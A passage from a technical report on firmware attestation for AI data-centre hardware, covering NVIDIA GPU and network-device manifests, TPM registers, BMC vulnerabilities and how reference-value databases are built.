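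The rule covers only the indexes that are active in a manifest. If the GPU also reported a value at index 13, and neither manifest had an active entry there, that value would not affect the result. A pass therefore does not necessarily mean that the verifier compared all 64 records. In NVIDIA's sample manifest for a Blackwell GPU, for example, the entries at indexes 0 and 1 are inactive and contain only zeros. Anyone with both manifests for a GPU can count how many measurements the verifier will compare.

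If every check succeeds, the user can switch the GPU into its ready state and start sending it confidential work.

### What the records cover

NVIDIA lists six kinds of component that it measures on a GPU:

- static hardware configuration, the parameters of the GPU's basic set-up
- firmware and VBIOS
- hardware initialisation state, which the GPU captures as it starts
- runtime state, meaning settings and conditions during operation
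- driver microcode, the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU
- signed opaque data, which NVIDIA describes only as proprietary structures used in attestation

Only the VBIOS and the driver microcode are clearly firmware. Most of the other categories describe how the GPU is set up, so this check is quite different from hashing a firmware image.

NVIDIA's check uses many measurements instead of a single hash of the firmware image. Anyone with the image file can recompute its hash, but NVIDIA's guides do not explain how to compute the measurements from the file. The measurements might not cover every byte on the flash chip, because NVIDIA chooses what to measure.

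The check can catch problems that a hash of the firmware image would miss. For example, someone could start the GPU in a developer mode without changing its firmware, and NVIDIA's troubleshooting guide lists that mode as a possible cause of a mismatch. The check also covers firmware that the driver loads, which a hash of the flash chip's contents would miss. But a GPU with genuine firmware can fail the check because of its hardware settings. NVIDIA reports that this happened to some Hopper GPUs after memory repairs.

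### Checking locally or through NVIDIA

The company in the example ran the comparison inside its own virtual machine. NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes this arrangement, in which the customer's machine both collects and checks the evidence. An ordinary local check does not work offline, because the machine must get the manifests from NVIDIA's RIM service and the certificate revocation status from its OCSP service.

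The alternative is the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS). The customer's machine collects the evidence and sends it to NRAS, which fetches the manifests, runs the checks and returns a signed result called a token. NVIDIA recommends this option in the title of its guide, *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*.

A good reason for that label is that malware in the customer's virtual machine could tamper with a local verifier and make it approve anything, but could not forge NVIDIA's signature on a token. The token is also useful to third parties. A hospital that sends patient data to the rented GPU, for instance, could check NVIDIA's signature on the token without trusting the company's own verifier.

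A customer who uses NRAS has to trust NVIDIA to run the verifier properly, as well as to make the GPU and supply the reference values. NVIDIA says NRAS runs in a secure, attested enclave, which should protect it from tampering, but customers may find this hard to confirm for themselves. NVIDIA's *Releases*, the NRAS change log, records that the company deprecated an interface named "attestation-docs" in August 2024, but it mentions no replacement.

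With the local verifier, the customer can read the source code and watch the comparison. This protects against a fault or break-in at NRAS, but the customer still depends on NVIDIA. If NVIDIA signed a malicious release and published a manifest for it, both verifiers would approve a GPU running it.

The local option is no better for privacy either. NVIDIA warns in its notices for both the RIM service and NRAS that it collects customers' IP addresses and information that uniquely identifies their GPUs. A local verifier must also request the revocation status of the GPU's own certificate, and that request identifies the GPU.

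Sites that cannot connect to the internet have a third option. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, a system that runs on the customer's premises and keeps copies of the manifests and revocation data. Customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to use it. The stored revocation data can be out of date, so a site that rarely refreshes its copies might keep accepting a release that NVIDIA has withdrawn.

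### What Intel's verifier leaves to NVIDIA

Intel's Trust Authority service checks a confidential virtual machine and its GPUs together. According to Intel, Trust Authority itself verifies the evidence from the Intel processor but forwards the GPU's evidence to NRAS. When NRAS returns its token, Trust Authority checks the certificate behind the token and copies the result into a larger token of its own. Customers therefore do not get a second opinion on the GPU from this service.

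Intel's signature on the combined token therefore shows that Intel received a GPU result from NVIDIA, not that Intel compared any GPU measurements. Intel's service also depends on NVIDIA's. If NRAS is unavailable, Trust Authority returns an error and issues no token, even if nothing is wrong with the processor. If NRAS is slow, the nonce may expire before the check finishes.

Trust Authority can also use a local verifier for the GPU, in which case NRAS no longer makes the decision. The manifests and revocation answers still come from NVIDIA.

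The combined token is still useful because the GPU relies on the confidential virtual machine for part of its protection, and Intel says that checking the GPU alone is not a complete solution. The customer has to read both sections of the token, because a program that read only the GPU result could approve a machine whose platform is out of date. In one of Intel's sample tokens, for example, the GPU section reports overall success, while the processor section gives the platform's status as "OutOfDate" and lists six security advisories.

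### Reading the result

The current version of NVIDIA's result format has 31 fields for each GPU, and an overall result for the whole request. These are the most useful ones:

| Field | What it reports |
|---|---|
| `x-nvidia-overall-att-result` | Whether attestation succeeded for the whole request |
| `measres` | Whether the measurements matched the manifests |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-nonce-match` | Whether the report contains the right nonce |
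| `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-signature-verified` | Whether the signature on the report is valid |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-driver-rim-version-match` | Whether the driver manifest is for the driver version in use |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-vbios-rim-version-match` | The same for the VBIOS manifest |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-vbios-index-no-conflict` | Whether the two manifests avoid using the same active index |
| `secboot` | Whether secure boot is on |
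| `dbgstat` | Whether the GPU's debugging facilities are on |
| `ueid` | The GPU's identifier |
| `x-nvidia-attestation-warning` | A warning that a certificate is on hold |

Intel gives an example of a mixed result from a server with two Blackwell GPUs. The first GPU passes. For the second, `measres` shows a failed comparison and both version-match fields are false. The manifests' signatures are valid, so the manifests were genuine but did not match the GPU's versions. The overall result is false because one GPU failed, but the separate entries let the operator take that GPU out of service and keep the other running.

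A relying party may need to check more than the overall result. Intel's sample policy for secure boot, for instance, also tests `secboot` for every GPU. The `ueid` field helps to catch a relayed report only if someone compares it with a list of the GPUs that should be in the machine.

Newer versions of the format give more detail about certificates but less about mismatches. In version 1, the remote service's result could include the index of each mismatched measurement, along with the reported and expected values. Versions 2 and 3 lack these fields, so `measres` can show that there was a mismatch but not which measurements differed. One of NVIDIA's older local tools prints the mismatched indexes, and a customer who has the report and the manifests could also find them by repeating the comparison.

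### Manifests on hold and revoked manifests

A genuine old release with a known flaw will still match its own manifest. NVIDIA can stop such a release from passing by revoking the certificate behind the manifest. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* says the revocation service is meant to stop verifiers from trusting revoked or compromised manifests. Once a certificate is revoked, according to the troubleshooting guide, the driver or VBIOS is no longer usable and users must switch to another version.

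This gives the check some protection against rollback, but a GPU running a flawed release can still pass until NVIDIA revokes the manifest for that release. An operator that wants a stricter check has to write its own policy, such as accepting only one driver version.

A certificate can also be on hold, which usually means that the issuer has suspended it and may later lift the suspension. NVIDIA instead uses holds to mark manifests for pre-release drivers. Until December 2024, NRAS passed a GPU whose manifest had this status. NVIDIA then changed the service so that these GPUs fail unless the customer explicitly accepts pre-release drivers. The result also carries a warning if a certificate is on hold. The change was sensible, because a company may want to test an unfinished driver but should not end up running one without agreeing to it.

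Certificates also expire. In Intel's sample results, the certificate behind the VBIOS manifest expires in October 2027, the one behind the driver manifest in December 2027, and the GPU's own certificate in the year 9999. The general edition of NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* tells users to move to a newer driver or VBIOS if a manifest's certificate has expired. If an operator never updates, a GPU may therefore stop passing the check even though neither the GPU nor its firmware has changed.

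### What outsiders cannot tell

A customer can see that the value at index 12 differs from the manifest, but may be unable to find out what that value measures. NVIDIA names the entries in its sample manifest "Measurement_0", "Measurement_1" and so on, and its list of six categories does not show which indexes belong to each category.

The labels can also be misleading. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a developer describes loading a modified version of NVIDIA's kernel driver, the part of the driver that runs with the operating system's full privileges. The modified version passed the check, although the developer had expected it to fail because they assumed the driver manifest contained hashes of this software.

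The developer asked what the driver measurements cover and whether anyone could reproduce them without querying a GPU. A reply explained that they cover firmware the driver loads onto the GPU, and that NVIDIA's attestation "does not check the kernel driver directly". The reply did not explain what each index covers or how to reproduce the values.

That distinction matters for security because the kernel driver runs on the main processor and negotiates the keys that protect data travelling to and from the GPU. A malicious driver could leak those keys even if the GPU passed every test. The developer correctly concluded that the customer must verify the driver as part of the check on the virtual machine. However, a customer who saw "driver" among the successful results could easily think that NVIDIA had already verified this driver.

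More broadly, Gu and colleagues found it difficult to judge whether the system meets its security requirements, because NVIDIA's software is closed and public specifications are lacking. The kernel driver was the only open-source component they could modify and study, so they had to speculate about parts of the rest. When they scanned the H100's control registers with confidential computing switched on, 1,042 fields still returned non-zero values to the host. Public documents did not explain what all of these fields did, and the researchers called on NVIDIA to explain why they needed to remain accessible.

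The comparison is still useful despite the secrecy, because a verifier can detect that a value has changed without knowing what it represents. But when a check fails at index 12, for example, an operator who doesn't know what that index covers cannot tell whether to suspect a changed setting, a hardware fault or malicious firmware. The secrecy also makes it hard for an independent researcher to find out what NVIDIA has left unmeasured.

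Researchers could recover some of the missing information by comparing the manifests for successive driver releases to see which indexes change, or by altering one setting at a time on a test GPU to see which measurements change. These experiments might show what many of the measurements cover, but they could not prove that every important part of the firmware is measured. To prove that, NVIDIA would need to publish what the measurement at each index covers and how the GPU computes it.

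## Which network devices and other makers' accelerators can be checked?

NVIDIA publishes reference values for its GPUs, network cards, DPUs and at least one of its switch systems. AMD advertises attestation for its Instinct GPUs, but its product documents do not explain where customers could get the reference values.

NVIDIA supports SPDM attestation on its ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 network cards, its BlueField-3 DPU and its NVLink 6 switch chip. It describes its role as endorser and supplier of reference values, so that other companies can write the verifier.

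### What a CoRIM file contains

The reference values for these devices come in a concise reference integrity manifest (CoRIM), a format that the IETF has been drafting. According to NVIDIA's *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM)*, a CoRIM holds one or more modules called CoMIDs, each of which lists reference values for a device's hardware and firmware. An outer envelope around the CoRIM can carry a signature. The files use CBOR, a compact binary encoding, whereas NVIDIA's GPU manifests use XML.

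An IETF wiki page takes apart the file for one ConnectX-7 release, which NVIDIA's RIM service supplied in April 2025. With the hashes shortened, it contains:

```
Signed envelope (signer: NVIDIA)
  CoRIM  ConnectX-7_28.39.4082
    Signing certificate: web address and SHA-256 hash
    CoMID  15b3102115b3003300-28.39.4082
      1   00000001
      2   f8f6ea6f...
      3   0598af8e...
      4   52cf172e...
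      5   6ac2edc7...
```

The first part of the CoMID's name identifies the card by the codes it reports to the server: the vendor (15b3), the device (1021), the vendor and model of the board, and one extra byte. The value at index 1, 1.0.0, appears to be the version of the measurement layout. The other four values are SHA-512 hashes.

The file gives the address and hash of the signing certificate instead of including the certificate. A verifier must fetch the certificate and check that it chains to a root the verifier already trusts. A matching hash alone is weak evidence that the file is genuine, because a forger could point the file to their own certificate. The IETF page recommends the more common practice of putting the whole certificate chain in the envelope.

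This certificate is valid from January 2025 to the end of 2039, so a ConnectX-7 is unlikely to fail a check because its manifest has expired, as can happen with a GPU. But the certificate's name suggests that NVIDIA uses it for ConnectX-7 files in general. If so, revoking it to withdraw one flawed release would also withdraw the good ones, so operators would need their own rule about which versions to accept.

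The format is also still changing. NVIDIA's files follow the sixth draft, and the seventh draft removed two markers from the start of the file. NVIDIA's instructions for its switches include a step to cut off the first six bytes of a file before opening it with the standard tool.

### What NVIDIA includes for a ConnectX-7

NVIDIA's *ConnectX-7 Measurements* lists what the card reports and which values the CoRIM contains:

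| Measurement | In the CoRIM? |
|---|---|
| M-0: security settings in fuses and straps | No |
| M-1: first replaceable code | Yes |
| M-2: code for the second stage of start-up | Yes |
| M-3: code that runs during operation | Yes |
| M-4: a manifest of hashes | Yes |
| Version of the measurement layout | Yes |
| Device identifier (firmware released after April 2025) | Yes |
| Status of debug tokens (planned for later firmware) | Yes, and every bit must be zero |

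Fuses are bits the maker sets permanently in the chip, and straps are connections on the board that select options when the power comes on.

According to NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Manifest*, the file includes only measurements that affect the device's security. This is a sensible way to avoid failures over harmless differences, but it doesn't explain why M-0 is missing, since NVIDIA calls those fuses and straps "security parameters". A more likely explanation is that the settings differ between cards, so no single published value could match them all. NVIDIA gives that reason for omitting serial numbers and other unit-specific values from its switch manifests.

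Because of this omission, a verifier has nothing to compare with M-0, so a card with the right firmware but unsafe fuse settings could pass. An operator can record each card's M-0 at delivery and check later that it has not changed. This would catch tampering after delivery, but not a card that arrived with the wrong settings.

NVIDIA's documents give conflicting layouts for the measurements, so anyone writing a verifier should also test it on a real card. The list of ConnectX-7 measurements puts M-0 at index 1 and the layout version at index 6, but the description of the manifest and the file from April 2025 both put the layout version at index 1. One document also describes M-4 as a manifest of hashes, while another describes it as "boot level 4 firmware". A verifier that followed the wrong document could compare a hash of the fuses with a version number and reject every good card.

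### ConnectX-8 and BlueField-3

The newer ConnectX-8 reports much more about its configuration. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Measurements* defines 51 indexes in its latest layout, but 31 are reserved and contain no information. The CoRIM includes 17 of the other 20. They cover two firmware images, four sets of firmware settings, the hardware configuration shared by all cards of the model, version numbers and device identifiers. Two more must equal the firmware identifiers in the card's certificates, which ties the signing keys to the firmware, as DICE is designed to do.

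One of the 17 values shows whether anyone has used a debug token, a credential that unlocks support or debugging functions. The reference value is zero, so a card fails the check if someone has applied a token since the last reset, even if its firmware is genuine. An earlier layout reserved the same index and set every bit to one, so a verifier that ignored the layout version would misread it.

The three values left out are a hash of card-specific hardware settings, a block of debug data that includes the card's unique identifier, and the minimum security versions that the card will accept. The minimum versions matter for rollback, because a card can run the newest release and match its manifest but still allow an old one to be installed. An operator who wants to rule that out has to read the minimum versions and set a policy for them.

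BlueField-3 is a DPU, so its firmware has to start a set of Arm processors as well as the network hardware. NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Measurements* lists 11 values. The reference files include hashes of three firmware images, one each for the network hardware, the Arm processors and a component called the PSC. They also include the layout version and the device identifier. NVIDIA divides the values between two CoMIDs, one for the network hardware and one for the rest of the chip.

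The six values without references are hashes of rollback counters and security settings. NVIDIA labels all six "instance-based", meaning specific to one unit. The operating system that runs on the Arm processors does not appear in any of the 11 entries. An operator should therefore not take a pass as evidence about that system, which can hold an attacker's software as a server's operating system can.

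### Switches

NVIDIA's GB200 NVL systems connect their GPUs through switch trays, and each tray is a computer with several kinds of firmware. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* describes separate security chips, called external roots of trust, that measure the images for the BMC, the two switch chips, the main processor's boot firmware and an FPGA (a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured). Each image has two copies in flash, and the security chips measure both, along with their own firmware.

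The checker can query a tray's components through its BMC instead of contacting each chip directly. It logs in to the BMC, supplies a nonce and asks for signed measurements from a named component. The BMC passes the request on and returns the answer. A compromised BMC could block the exchange, but it could not forge the answer, because the signing key stays inside the security chip. This method works even for checking the BMC itself.

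The checker should always supply its own nonce, because the tray's command-line tool makes this optional and lets the BMC generate one instead.

A customer who rents GPUs will rarely have a login for the switch's BMC, but the cloud provider could pass along the customer's nonce and return the signed answer. The customer could then check the measurements without trusting the provider's account of them, but would still rely on the provider to connect the right switch to the right servers.

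NVIDIA's *SPDM Reference Measurements* explains that the tray has three update packages, each with its own CoRIM. The BMC's package also contains the FPGA's firmware, so if an operator updates only the BMC, the tray may no longer match any one package. The two switch chips share a CoMID because they should normally run the same release.

#### TPM registers

The switch's main processor also has a TPM, which records how the tray's operating system starts. A TPM stores measurements in platform configuration registers (PCRs). Software cannot write a chosen value to one of these registers during start-up. It can only add a measurement, which the TPM combines with the existing value:

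```
new value = H(old value || measurement)
```

H is the hash function, and || means the TPM joins the two inputs before hashing them. The final value depends on every measurement and on their order, so one different setting changes the whole register. This helps detect changes but makes it harder for a maker to publish one correct value for thousands of machines.

NVIDIA's *TPM Reference Measurements* therefore covers only registers that stay the same across units and configurations. NVIDIA's *TPM Measurements* shows that just two of the eight listed registers qualify:

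| Register | What it covers | Reference value? |
|---|---|---|
| PCR 0 | Core boot firmware and built-in drivers | Yes |
| PCR 1 | Configuration of the main processor's platform | No |
| PCR 2 and 3 | Additional UEFI drivers and applications, and their settings | No |
| PCR 4 | Bootloaders, including the kernel's | No |
| PCR 5 | Boot manager settings and the disk's partition table | No |
| PCR 6 | Values specific to the manufacturer | No |
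| PCR 7 | Secure boot policy and the authority that approved the code | Yes |

The missing value for PCR 4 is the most important gap. An attacker could install an old bootloader with a known flaw, signed by the same authority as the current one. PCR 4 would change, but PCR 0 and PCR 7 could stay the same, and the tray would then match everything NVIDIA publishes. To catch this, an operator with many identical trays can record PCR 4 on a tray it trusts and require the others to match.

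The TPM signs its registers with a key that NVIDIA installs before delivery, as NVIDIA's *TPM Certificates* explains. The checker gets these results from the switch's operating system over a separate management network, not through the BMC, so a full check needs access to both that network and the BMC.

### AMD Instinct

AMD's Instinct GPUs are the main alternative to NVIDIA's for operators that buy their own accelerators. In a May 2025 datasheet, AMD lists secure boot for the MI350 series, along with "Platform-Level DICE Identity & Attestation" to verify that a GPU is authentic. AMD says the newer MI455X has a root of trust built into the chip, with support for SPDM.

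These are the right components for a firmware check, but the descriptions leave out what a customer would need to run one. They do not list the measurements, provide reference values or confirm that the GPU signs the measurements, which is optional under SPDM. AMD's launch announcement for the MI400 series, which includes the MI455X, adds only that the GPUs have secure boot, encrypted links and other hardware protections (AMD, 2026).

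SPDM only reports measurements, so it cannot block firmware by itself, although AMD's white paper credits the protocol with providing a root of trust "to prevent the use of untrusted firmware".

AMD has documented a fuller procedure for another product, the MA35D video-processing card. *SPDM Attestation*, from Xilinx, the chip company AMD bought in 2022, describes how a security controller called Cerberus requests the card's measurements one at a time and compares them with CoRIM files, one for each firmware component. Version numbers that can only increase protect against rollback to older firmware. Instinct customers would benefit from equally detailed documentation.

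The table compares NVIDIA's network devices with AMD's GPUs. The dates for ConnectX-8 and BlueField-3 come from NVIDIA's *Document Revision History* (2023) and show when NVIDIA added each device to its attestation guide.

| Device | Does it produce signed measurements? | Published reference values | Who can run the check? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConnectX-7 | Yes, through SPDM | CoRIM files | The operator | April 2025 (example file) |
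| ConnectX-8 | Yes, through SPDM | CoRIM files | The operator | March 2025 |
| BlueField-3 | Yes, through SPDM | CoRIM files | The operator | January 2025 |
| GB200 NVL switch tray | Yes, through SPDM and a TPM | CoRIM files, but only two TPM registers | The operator, or a tenant with the provider's help | March 2026 |
| AMD MI350 series | AMD advertises attestation without giving details | Nothing published found | Customers must rely on AMD or their provider | May 2025 |
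| AMD MI455X | It supports SPDM, but AMD does not specify signed measurements | Nothing published found | Customers must rely on AMD or their provider | 2026 |

### Accelerators designed by cloud companies

Unlike people who buy a GPU, customers mostly use Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium and Microsoft's Maia through the chip designers' own clouds. In those clouds, the same company designs the accelerator, writes or approves its firmware, owns the server and controls the BMC.

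That arrangement has some security advantages, because the company can record every chip's identity before installation and strictly control updates. It can also compare the firmware with private reference values, which may be an excellent check. But a customer who sees only the result has to trust the company that reports it.

An independent check would require the provider to offer signed measurements, a certificate chain and public reference values, as NVIDIA does for its GPUs. A signed report about the customer's virtual machine is not enough, because it may cover the software on the main processor but not the accelerator's firmware.

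Intel's Gaudi is closer to AMD's Instinct in this respect, because Intel sells it to server makers and an operator can own the whole machine. An operator who owns the machine can access the device, but still needs Intel's reference values or a trusted sample from which to record its own. Buyers should ask for the list of measurements and a sample manifest before they sign a contract.

### What Caliptra would change

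Most roots of trust are proprietary, so customers have to trust code they cannot read. Caliptra is an alternative whose hardware design and firmware are both public. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA introduced it in 2022 as a small security processor that companies can build into larger chips, such as accelerators.

Caliptra's permanent code measures its first replaceable firmware and derives signing keys using DICE. Caliptra can then record and sign measurements of the larger chip's firmware. Researchers can examine the code that takes the first measurement; the equivalent code on the Dell laptop in *BIOS Chronomancy* was replaceable. Makers that adopt the design would also have less reason to invent their own way of producing evidence, so it would be easier to write one verifier for several brands.

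A public design would not make the rest of the accelerator's firmware public. The maker would still have to measure all the important parts and publish the expected values. A public design also does not prove that a particular chip follows it, since a factory could introduce a flaw or the maker could change the circuit.

A company's support for the Caliptra project is also weak evidence that a given product contains Caliptra. AMD, for instance, helped to introduce it, but its security description of the MI455X mentions only a "silicon root of trust". A buyer would need the maker to confirm which design and version the exact model uses.

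### The BMC

The server maker determines how well anyone can check the BMC, because it chooses the controller, its firmware and any separate chip that measures that firmware. On NVIDIA's GB200 switch tray, such a chip signs a measurement of the BMC's image, and NVIDIA publishes the reference value. A server without such a chip may offer only the BMC's own version number, which iLOBleed showed that malware can fake.

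This uneven coverage is worrying because attackers already use BMCs. *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026), a presentation at the Black Hat security conference, traces the history of these attacks, including the JungleSec ransomware in 2018 and the iLOBleed implant in 2021. In June 2025 the US government added a flaw in American Megatrends' MegaRAC firmware to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited.

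#### The flaws reported in August 2026

HD Moore, who runs the security company runZero, presented a new set of BMC flaws in August 2026. runZero lists eight affected implementations, including OpenBMC, MegaRAC and the controllers in Dell, HPE, Supermicro and Fujitsu servers. An attacker could use the flaws to control or disrupt a BMC, and possibly to move from it to other machines. runZero is withholding the technical details until the makers have had time to respond.

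Some of the flaws affect AI hardware directly. TechSpot's *Thousands of server motherboards are vulnerable to controller flaws that could give* (2026) reports that NVIDIA systems derived from OpenBMC are among those with a weakness in the login procedure of IPMI, an old protocol for managing servers remotely. An attacker can use this weakness to get limited access, then combine it with other flaws to take full control.

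TechSpot reports that more than 86,000 BMCs are reachable from the internet and that up to 75,000 of them are open to a 2013 flaw that leaks password hashes. Moore's slides list 83,659 BMCs, but only 24,129 hosts that returned a password hash. The lower figure is better evidence for the old flaw because the slides show how Moore's team tested for it and excluded decoys. The problem persists in current products, as NVIDIA's researchers found that the IPMI login in the American Megatrends firmware still leaked password hashes.

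A well-run AI data centre should not expose its BMCs to the internet, but a private network is only a partial defence. In runZero's scan of 126,761 BMCs inside corporate networks, nearly 29 per cent had at least one critical vulnerability, according to TechSpot. runZero sells software for finding such devices, so it benefits from the attention. Its advice to restrict access and install updates is still sound, regardless of the exact figures.

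More flaws are likely to be found. Moore's team used language models to help analyse 282 firmware versions from 40 makers, processing 38 billion tokens (units of text) in a month. The project produced 123 confirmed findings, and other researchers or attackers could use the same approach.

A firmware check can help if an attacker uses one of these flaws to install an altered BMC image, provided a separate chip takes the measurement. It will not reveal an attacker who only adds an administrator account, because the image stays the same. Operators also need to review the BMC's accounts and settings, and to keep its management port on a network that tenants cannot reach.

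## How is a reference database built, and who vouches for its entries?

An operator can get reference values from the company that made the firmware, from its own machines, or from a third party that collects firmware from many makers.

| | Maker's signed manifests | Operator's own baseline | Third party's collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where do the values come from? | The maker's build process | Machines the operator assumes are clean | Releases from many makers |
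| Can it cover a device whose maker publishes no values? | No | Yes, if the operator can measure the device or copy its image | Yes, if the collector can get the firmware |
| Can it cover the operator's own settings? | Rarely | Yes | Rarely |
| Can it reveal tampering before delivery? | Yes | Only if some machines escaped it | Yes |

### The maker's manifests

The maker knows what firmware it released, so its manifests should be the most accurate source. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) Information Model* (2024) requires every manifest to include its creator's name and signature. The document describes the reference values as "known to be correct according to the entity" that made the platform or one of its parts. The signature proves only who made that claim, so the operator has to decide whether to believe it.

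Other companies can sign manifests too. Before an AI server reaches its operator, a system integrator may have configured it and a reseller may have installed software. The specification allows any company that changes the reference values to issue a supplementary manifest. For example, if a maintenance company changes the measured configuration by setting a BIOS password, it would issue a manifest with the new values. Each later manifest refers to an earlier one by its identifier, so a verifier can follow these links to reconstruct the machine's history.

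A server maker can also include a component maker's manifest in its own without invalidating the component maker's signature. This suits AI servers, whose GPUs, network cards and BMCs often come from different companies. The operator still needs a rule about who may vouch for what, because a reseller may have a good reason to change a BIOS setting but should not supply a new hash for the GPU's firmware.

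The weakness of these manifests is that the maker judges its own firmware and decides what to measure, which releases to list and when to withdraw a flawed one. If attackers alter a release before the maker signs it, the manifest will list the altered version as good.

### The operator's own baseline

An operator can measure a machine that it assumes is clean, save the results as a baseline, and compare later measurements with that baseline. This doesn't need the maker's cooperation, and the baseline can include values that makers leave out, such as the fuse settings missing from NVIDIA's ConnectX-7 manifest. Commercial tools automate this process. Eclypsium lets customers set a baseline for one device or for a group, and a feature that Eclypsium (2025) announced in December flags any device whose components differ from a reference profile.

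A baseline is reliable only if the first machine was clean. If someone altered every card in a shipment, the operator would record the altered firmware as normal, and every card would match it. Operators can reduce this risk by comparing machines from different shipments and suppliers, since an attacker is less likely to have reached them all. They can also read the flash chips of a few machines directly, or check the baseline against the maker's values where those exist.

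An operator has to record a new baseline after every legitimate update, because the updated devices no longer match the old one. If an attacker alters a device during the same maintenance period, the operator may record the attacker's image along with the good ones. It is safer to install the update on one isolated machine, record the values there, and require the rest of the fleet to match them.

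### A collection across many makers

A third party can spread the cost of collecting firmware over many customers and can cover makers that publish no manifests. Eclypsium (2023) describes its library as an allow list, which its platform uses to identify any firmware not on the list.

The weakness is that customers rely on a curator who neither wrote the firmware nor owns the machines. One wrong label can affect every customer, and they usually can't inspect a commercial collection to find the mistake.

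The curator begins by gathering firmware releases, many of which are on makers' support sites. Others are never published, such as a version that a factory installs before the first update or a build for one large cloud company. The curator may have to get these from the maker under an agreement or copy them from a customer's machine. A copy from a machine is weaker evidence because someone may already have altered the firmware.

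The next step is to check the maker's signature on each release and record where and when the file was obtained. A valid signature is not always enough, because signing keys can leak. Hughes, Limonciello and colleagues, in *Host Security ID Specification*, report that Lenovo leaked several private keys for boot firmware in 2022. Anyone with one of those keys can sign firmware that disables Secure Boot on the affected machines. A curator that records the source can treat a signed file from Lenovo's own site differently from one of unknown origin. If the curator keeps the original file, it can also notice when a maker's site later offers a different file under the same version number.

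Further tests can catch the maker's mistakes. The Linux Vendor Firmware Service (LVFS), a free service through which makers distribute updates to Linux machines, unpacks every UEFI update it receives. According to LVFS's *Firmware Testing*, it compares any processor microcode inside with earlier uploads and fails the update if the microcode has reverted to an older version. It also checks the signatures on the programs inside the update. A quality-assurance user can waive either failure, so the curator's judgement, as well as the automated tests, can decide what gets in.

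The curator then unpacks each release. TechNadu's *How Firmware Risks Are Exposed Through SBOM Mapping, Exploitability Checks*, an interview about firmware analysis, describes the method as recognising the format, separating the volumes, file systems and archives inside, and repeating until nothing is left to unpack. Tools that recognise only common formats may fail on accelerator firmware in particular, because few outsiders have studied it. If the release is a patch, the curator has to apply it to the right earlier version, or the hashes will be of a file that no device runs.

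The curator excludes the regions that differ between healthy devices, such as those for serial numbers, network addresses and settings, then hashes each remaining component. The curator labels each hash with the device model, component, version and source. The label should also include the hash function and exactly which bytes were hashed, because a checker that starts one byte later will get a different hash.

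The database has to record which components belong together in each release, and the checker has to require a complete set from one release. Otherwise, an attacker could combine the main firmware from a card's newest release with a vulnerable bootloader from an old one. Both components are genuine, so both would pass a check against a plain list of known-good hashes.

Finally, the curator has to withdraw entries when a maker recalls a release or a researcher finds a serious flaw in it. Marking the entry as withdrawn, with a date and a reason, is better than deleting it, because an operator who finds the release on a machine will then know that it is genuine but unsafe. Without the entry, the firmware would look like an unknown image.

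### Two clean cards with different images

In this invented example, two network cards of the same model run the same genuine release. The table shows shortened hashes of each region of their flash chips.

| Region | Card A | Card B | In the database? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootloader | 5b0e… | 5b0e… | Yes |
| Main firmware | c913… | c913… | Yes |
| Serial number and network address | 71fa… | e82d… | No |
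| Settings | 0d46… | 9ab7… | No |
| Whole image | 48c2… | f35a… | No |

The whole-image hashes differ because every card has its own serial number and network address. If the curator had stored card A's whole-image hash as the reference value, card B and every other clean card would fail. With component hashes, both cards pass, because the bootloader and the main firmware match the release. If a third card had the same bootloader but a main firmware hash of 2e70…, it would fail, and the operator would know to examine the main firmware.

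Excluding regions from the check creates a place to hide code. Flash images often contain a table that shows where each region begins, and an attacker who could edit this table might relabel malicious code as settings. The database should therefore specify the boundaries itself or include the table among the components it hashes. The checker can also test whether the excluded data is plausible. For instance, a standard Ethernet address is six bytes long, so a region meant to hold one should not contain several kilobytes of code.

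### Files and measurements

The hash a curator computes from a downloaded file may not match the value a device reports. According to LVFS, some devices return a checksum they have calculated themselves. A useful database therefore has to store both the file's hash and the value the checker will receive.

Makers can also change the file without changing the code, for example by compressing it differently. Keysight, which tests hardware and firmware, says that for this reason the industry review programme it takes part in is moving from file hashes to measurements of running firmware.

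NVIDIA's GPUs are harder to cover because the company does not explain how to compute a GPU's measurements from the firmware file. To produce reference values itself, an independent curator would have to install each release on a real GPU and record the measurements. It would need the right board for every variant, and the values would be reliable only if that board was uncompromised. The curator could instead copy the values from NVIDIA's manifests, which would add convenience but not an independent check.

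### Earlier public databases

Curators have been collecting software hashes for decades. NIST's National Software Reference Library collects software, hashes the files and publishes the hashes, mainly so that investigators searching a computer can set aside familiar files. The library lists known files, which are not necessarily good. It includes some hacking tools, so an operator who used it as an allow list would approve them.

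LVFS is closer to a database of trusted firmware, because the makers themselves upload the releases. It's FOSS's *LVFS Has Turned Up the Heat on Vendors Who Won't Contribute* reports that LVFS has more than 20,000 firmware files in circulation. However, LVFS accepts only firmware that a device stores permanently, not firmware that the host loads each time the device starts. This is an important gap for AI hardware, because it would exclude the H100's scheduler firmware, which arrives with NVIDIA's driver.

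Apple built a check of this kind into macOS in 2017. About once a week, a tool called eficheck compared a Mac's boot firmware, except for the region that stores settings, with Apple's list of good versions. If it found a difference, it prompted the user to send a report to Apple. Apple had an easier task than a curator who covers many manufacturers, because it designed the computers, wrote the firmware and shipped the list with its own operating system.

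### What Eclypsium's figures count

Eclypsium has the largest published figures for a commercial firmware database aimed at AI data centres, but they are hard to interpret. *Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure* (2026), the company's proposal for the US Department of War, first describes 15 million "known good firmware images" and later "over 15 million cryptographic firmware hashes". Eclypsium's web page about AI data centres lists over 30 million "known-good device binaries", and an undated specifications page lists over 12 million hashes.

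An image usually means the whole contents of a device's firmware storage or a complete release, while a binary can be a single program inside that release. A curator can hash either. In its December announcement, Eclypsium said that one firmware package can contain between 10 and 19,950 files. If each of the 30 million binaries were a separate file and no two packages shared any, the collection could represent anywhere from about 1,500 to 3 million packages.

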